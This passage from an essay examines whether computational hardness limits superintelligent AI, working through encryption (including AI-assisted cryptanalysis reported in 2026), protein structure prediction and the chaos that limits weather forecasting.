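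van Rooij and colleagues do address the apparent success of AI. They write that systems look human-like only in undemanding tests and that rigorous ones reveal the difference. They also hold that existing systems miss even Dr. Ingenia's low standard. That is hard to believe for ordinary conversation, since a random string of 100 letters is almost never something a person would say, and a chatbot's reply often is. Formally, the theorem is about what happens as situations get longer without limit, so success at one length can't refute it. But for the same reason, it can't tell us that systems will fail at any length that people deal with.

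Evolution produced human minds by trial and error, without solving anything intractable, and the result runs on about 10 watts. *10 quick takes about AGI* treats evolution as an upper bound on how hard it can be to come up with algorithms for general reasoning. This bound is very loose, because the search took billions of years across a whole planet. Our case may also be atypical. Observers exist only on planets where such a search succeeded, so our own existence is weak evidence about how long it usually takes.

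Guerzhoy claims only that this proof doesn't rule out human-level AI, not that such AI is achievable. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a wider range of arguments. It finds that even those that can be stated formally are "far from admitting proof", usually because cognitive science isn't developed enough or because a worst-case result doesn't cover the average case. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, avoid the gap between worst-case and average-case results by arguing that minds are complex systems whose behavior no achievable model can capture. Their argument doesn't depend on how long any algorithm takes, so it has to be judged on other evidence.

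## Three forecasts worked through: encryption, protein structure and weather

People have said that breaking encryption, working out how proteins fold and forecasting the weather months ahead are too hard for any computer. The checks listed at the start lead to a different conclusion for each problem.

### "It could not break encryption"

Adams wants AI safeguards to rest on hard problems, as cryptography does, and writes that "serious people are (mostly) not worried that strong AI will obviate cryptography". Pimpale (2026) argues instead that public-key encryption depends on "shaky math assumptions" in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*.

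In *symmetric* encryption, the sender and the receiver share one secret key. The most widely used symmetric cipher is AES, which the US standards institute NIST adopted in 2001. In *public-key* encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the owner of the matching private key can read it. In RSA, for example, the published key includes a number N that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. Multiplying 59 by 61 gives 3,599 in one step, but recovering the two primes from 3,599 means searching for a divisor. In RSA-2048, N has 2,048 binary digits, or about 617 decimal ones.

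Nobody has proved that AES or RSA is secure. Checking a proposed key is easy, so if P = NP, an attacker could find the right one in polynomial time. A proof that such a cipher resists every fast attack would therefore prove that P ≠ NP. But a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't show that RSA is secure, because factoring isn't known to be NP-hard and probably isn't.

Even the upper bound on the time needed to factor large numbers long depended on unproved assumptions. That bound comes from the *number field sieve*, the fastest known method on ordinary computers. A security executive quoted in BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) says that AI-generated papers from Google Research proved the sieve's running time without those assumptions. The papers don't make the sieve faster.

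One form of encryption, the *one-time pad*, has been proved secure against every algorithm. It adds a random key to the message, letter by letter, and never uses the same key again. The letters are added as numbers, with A as 0, B as 1 and so on, starting again at A after Z. Suppose an attacker intercepts QBXM. If the key was YIXO, the message was STAY. If the key was LQTI, it was FLEE. Every four-letter message corresponds to exactly one key, and all keys are equally likely, so an attacker who tries them all has no way to recognise the right one.

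Claude Shannon published the proof in 1949. He also showed that a cipher this secure needs a key at least as long as the message. Two people who want to exchange a gigabyte must first share a gigabyte of random key, so hardly anyone uses the method.

Ciphers with short keys differ in how much structure an attacker can exploit. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a public-key system needs a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse, with a shortcut for the key's owner. People have found only a handful of mathematical problems that meet these requirements. Symmetric ciphers need no shortcut, so their designers can give them as little mathematical structure as they like.

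In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could exploit a repeating pattern to factor numbers in polynomial time. No quantum computer is yet large enough to factor the numbers used in real keys, but NIST has adopted post-quantum standards to prepare for one. Several of these standards rely on the difficulty of lattice problems, and they use lattices with extra algebraic structure for efficiency.

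On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. It takes n^O(log n) steps, slightly more than polynomial, where n is the size of each structured part. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest standard keys. The standards also keep n at 256 and increase security by adding more parts, so n doesn't grow with the key. Anthropic reported no better attack on lattices without the extra structure.

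In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) recalls asking in 2022 why the standards didn't use less structured lattices and accept larger keys. He never got an answer that fully made sense to him.

In encryption, the defender has the advantage of choosing the inputs. Cryptographers pick a problem they believe is hard on average and generate random instances of it, whereas nobody designs a delivery round to be hard. Cryptographers can also make the instances larger. Doubling an RSA key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits makes the owner's calculations take about eight times as long with schoolbook arithmetic, but it makes an attack with the number field sieve take about a billion times as long.

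An attacker may not have to solve those instances. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists ways intelligence agencies have got around encryption, including stolen keys, tampered hardware and software bugs. It concludes that the exact difficulty of factoring is "often among the least of the factors" that determine security.

There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit keys, too many for anyone to list in a table, but attackers can sometimes do part of the work in advance. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers used the same few prime numbers to set up secret keys. After a week of computing on one 512-bit prime, they needed about a minute to break each connection that used it.

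Attackers can also store messages now and break them later. The US National Security Agency warns in an advisory that adversaries are already doing this (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). A message that must stay secret for 20 years needs a cipher that can withstand every algorithm anyone finds in that time.

### What AI-assisted attacks achieved in 2026

Without a proof that a cipher is secure, the evidence for its security is that people have tried to break it and failed. In 2026, people began using AI systems in these attempts.

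HAWK was a candidate post-quantum standard for digital signatures, which show who sent a message, and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Finding it took about 60 hours and $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduces the number of steps needed from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The attack still takes exponential time, so larger keys would resist it, but they would have to be twice as long to provide the intended security. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme.

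Green points out that the attack combines well-known tools and needs no fundamentally new mathematics. He thinks too few people have studied the problems behind public-key cryptography for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain undiscovered.

AES held up much better. Mythos sped up the best attack on a weakened version, with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling, by a factor of 200 to 800. But that attack requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, and it doesn't work on the full cipher.

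The public record for factoring RSA numbers was broken twice in September. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number on September 3. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis used Claude to factor an 896-bit number, and his *RSA-896* (2026) gives its two prime factors. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), the second factorization took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (a GPU is the kind of chip that also runs AI models).

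The September records came from adapting existing factoring software to faster chips. The number field sieve takes roughly

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

steps, where ln is the natural logarithm and exp(x) is e to the power x. We can use this formula to extend Eisele's figure to larger keys, if we ignore memory limits and assume that any number of chips can share the work perfectly.

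| Key | Work compared with RSA-896 | GPU-years | Time with a million GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 896 bits | 1 | 30 | 16 minutes |
| 1,024 bits | about 30 | about 900 | about 8 hours |
| 2,048 bits | about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ | about a trillion | about a million years |

More computing therefore threatens 1,024-bit keys but not 2,048-bit ones. In *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, Ivezic (2026) also judges RSA-2048 to be beyond what ordinary computers can factor.

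A better algorithm could change this. The running-time formula for the sieve's main predecessor had powers of 1/2 in place of 1/3 and 2/3. For a 2,048-bit number, the number field sieve cuts the work by a factor of about 800 million. If a new algorithm changed the powers to 1/4 and 3/4 and the constant stayed the same, factoring RSA-2048 would take about a hundredth of the work that RSA-896 takes now. Antoine Joux made such an improvement in 2013 for a related problem, the discrete logarithm in certain number systems, and within months he and others had got close to polynomial time. No one has published anything similar for factoring.

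On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they write that the weaknesses are "in the underlying mathematics and have always existed". This suggests that the attacks rely on better algorithms rather than more computing power, but the companies named no ciphers and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected.

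Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, says he was briefed on the discovery. In a post that Tsai quotes, he gives advice about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". Elliptic curves are the other common basis for public-key systems. Tsai also quotes a report that British cybersecurity officials have confirmed the discovery but see no immediate threat.

Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) denies that the foundations of cryptography are crumbling. She argues that we should trust a cipher because it has withstood scrutiny, and that AI adds to that scrutiny. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which may bias her, but the AES result fits her view. The attack on HAWK does too, because it came before anyone relied on the scheme.

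The general claim that a superintelligent system could not break encryption is therefore unfounded. No system can read a message encrypted with a properly used one-time pad from the encrypted text alone, and almost certainly none will find a random 256-bit AES key by trying all 10⁷⁷ possibilities. AES will probably also resist cleverer attacks, but nobody has proved that it will.

It is safer to predict that some widely used public-key systems will turn out to be weaker than people thought, and the December statement suggests that this has already happened. We can't confidently say which ones will last. CIRG's cryptographers recommend combining schemes that rely on different mathematics and making each one easy to replace.

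### "It could not predict how proteins fold"

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, and its function largely depends on the shape it folds into. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a post in which Naam writes that "even some important scenarios of protein folding are exponentially difficult". Cyrus Levinthal made a similar observation in 1969. If each of 100 amino acids could take only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, yet many proteins fold in less than a second.

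The hardness proofs concern simplified models. In the best-known one, the *HP model*, a protein is a string of beads on a grid. Each bead is either H, which avoids water, or P, which doesn't. Beads next to each other in the string must sit on neighboring grid points, and no two beads can share a point. The task is to fold the string so that as many pairs of H beads as possible sit on neighboring grid points, not counting pairs that are already neighbors in the string.

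The string HPPH can take five shapes on a flat grid, not counting rotations and reflections. Only the U shape brings the two H beads together, so it is the best fold. The number of shapes grows exponentially with the length of the string.

In 1998 two teams proved that finding the best fold is NP-hard, one on flat grids and the other on three-dimensional ones. The second proof, by Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton, translates a packing puzzle into a string of beads. Roughly, the H beads can form a perfect cube only if the puzzle's items fit into their boxes.

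As with the suitcase and the knapsack problem, these proofs apply to biology only if we can translate every packing puzzle into a protein that some organism makes. Nobody has done this, and there is good reason to think it can't be done.

A real protein cannot search through 10⁴⁷ shapes. If its sequence made folding a hard computational problem, the protein would get stuck in one of many poor shapes, and evolution would tend to eliminate it. Most natural proteins therefore fold easily.

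A computer can follow the same process by simulating the forces between atoms. A millisecond of folding takes about 5 × 10¹¹ steps of 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds each. In 2011 D. E. Shaw Research simulated the folding of twelve small proteins on a purpose-built supercomputer.

Evolution provides a second shortcut. Related species have slightly different versions of the same protein. If two amino acids touch, a change in one often goes along with a change in the other. By comparing thousands of versions, a program can work out which parts of the chain are close together without trying any folds.

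The practical task also differs from the one in the proofs, because biologists want to know the shape a protein actually takes, which isn't always the one with the lowest energy. A perfect energy minimiser would be wrong about the bacterial enzyme alpha-lytic protease, for example, which is less stable folded than unfolded and stays folded only because a high energy barrier keeps it from unfolding.

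Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 uses these evolutionary comparisons, and its training data included about 170,000 known structures. In 2020 it entered CASP, a blind test in which teams predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. The main score averages the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, about the width of an atom).

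AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100. On the hardest targets its median was 87, compared with about 40 for the best team in 2016. The structures were unpublished, so the network couldn't have memorised them. These results are consistent with the NP-hardness proofs, because AlphaFold doesn't find the best fold of arbitrary strings.

Several parts of the problem were still difficult for these systems in tests published up to 2025:

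- **Proteins without a fixed shape.** When DeepMind applied AlphaFold 2 to nearly all human proteins in 2021, it could place 58% of the amino acids with confidence. Many of the others belong to stretches that have no stable shape to predict.
- **Proteins with two shapes.** Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter tested AlphaFold 2 on proteins that switch between two folds. In 94% of cases, its predictions matched one fold and missed the other.
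- **Altered proteins.** AlphaFold often predicts almost the same shape after a mutation that would make the real protein fall apart. In 2025 Matthew Masters and colleagues altered the parts of a protein that hold a small molecule in place. Newer systems, including AlphaFold 3, often still put the molecule there.

The last weakness suggests that the networks rely partly on resemblance to known structures and have learned only some of the physics. They may therefore do worse on sequences unlike any found in nature.

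AI can already predict how most natural proteins with one stable shape fold, so the claim that it could not is false for those proteins. We can also be fairly confident that better systems will predict how mutations affect proteins and how proteins switch between shapes, because these processes happen quickly in real proteins through ordinary physics. Biologists don't need a system that finds the best fold of every HP string in polynomial time, which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

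### "It could not forecast the weather months ahead"

An existing supercomputer could easily produce a 90-day weather forecast, but the forecast would be wrong. A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into cells and repeatedly calculates how the air in each one changes over the next few minutes. The work is proportional to the number of cells times the number of steps, so a 90-day forecast takes only nine times as long as a 10-day one.

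In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simple weather simulation from a printout that rounded 0.506127 to 0.506. The difference between the two runs doubled about every four simulated days, and in the second month the runs stopped resembling each other. This fits the arithmetic, since 0.000127 grows to 1 after about 13 doublings, or 52 days. Systems that magnify small differences like this are called *chaotic*.

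In real weather, small errors double faster, in roughly two days. If the error at the start is e₀, then after t days it is about

e₀ × 2^(t/2),

until it is as large as the difference between two random days at the same time of year. Suppose a temperature forecast is useful as long as its error is below 3.2 °C.

| Error at the start | How long the forecast is useful |
|---|---|
| 0.1 °C | 10 days |
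| 0.05 °C | 12 days |
| 0.01 °C | about 17 days |
| 0.0001 °C | about 30 days |
| 0.0000000000001 °C | about 90 days |

Halving the initial error gains only two days. A three-month forecast would require knowing the temperature everywhere to within a ten-trillionth of a degree.

This limit applies to every method that starts from the same measurements. If two states of the atmosphere produce the same readings on all our instruments but lead to different weather in June, no calculation made in March can determine which weather will occur. As with the one-time pad, the necessary information is missing, and more intelligence or computing can't supply it. A superintelligent system could design better instruments, but each improvement would extend its forecasts by only a few days.

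Lorenz argued in 1969 that even perfect instruments might not help much, because errors in small swirls of air grow faster than errors in large ones. In turbulence of the kind found below a few hundred kilometres, an error takes about 0.63 times as long to spread through swirls half as wide. Suppose it takes one day to spread from swirls 200 kilometres wide to swirls of 400 kilometres. Starting from ever smaller swirls then gives a total of

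1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … ≈ 2.7 days.

The total never exceeds 2.7 days, however small the first swirl is. If our instruments captured everything down to 200 kilometres, measuring all the smaller swirls perfectly would add only 1.7 days.

The atmosphere has some structure that makes rough forecasts possible months ahead. Oceans warm and cool slowly, and a warm Pacific in an El Niño year shifts the odds of rain in many countries for months. Forecasters can therefore say that a season will probably be wetter than usual, but not which days will be wet.

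AI models have greatly reduced the computing needed for each forecast by doing most of the computation in advance, during training. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, learned from 39 years of weather data. It produces a 10-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip. In tests, it was more accurate than the leading conventional model on 90% of 1,380 measures.

The gain in range is much smaller. By 2026, AI had extended useful forecasts by about a day. Forecasters often call a forecast useful if its predicted departures from normal weather have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real ones. By this standard, the Chinese model FuXi extended useful forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern from 9.25 to 10.5 days in 2023. Conventional forecasting had been gaining about a day per decade. Part of such gains can come from blurring, because a model trained to keep its average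 error low smooths out sharp features that it might misplace. Google DeepMind's GenCast avoids this by producing many sharp forecasts that together show the range of possibilities. The European forecasting centre began running its own AI model alongside its conventional one in 2025.

The exact limit is uncertain. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that making the initial errors ten times smaller would extend forecasts by up to five days, from the roughly ten days then possible to a limit of about two weeks. But in 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting states given to GraphCast and got forecasts that remained useful for more than 30 days.

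They found those adjustments by using the weather that followed, so nobody could have made the forecasts at the time. When they gave the same starting states to a different AI model, the improvement was much smaller, which suggests that the adjustments partly compensated for GraphCast's own errors. AI models may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is, since another study found that one of them fails to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. Still, the improved forecasts are a reason not to treat two weeks as a proven limit.

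A system might also try to change the weather instead of predicting it. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a remark attributed to John von Neumann that we shall predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Chaos would magnify a well-chosen push, but the system would have to know the state of the atmosphere precisely enough to choose it, and keep making corrections as new errors grew. No theorem rules this out, but nobody knows how to do it on a useful scale.

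We can be highly confident that a system that can't control the weather won't be able to tell in March, much better than the usual odds for the season do, whether it will rain in Paris on a particular June afternoon. This prediction is more certain than any about RSA, because a new algorithm could break RSA but couldn't recover measurements that nobody made. We can be much less sure whether useful daily forecasts will eventually reach two weeks ahead, three weeks or somewhat more.
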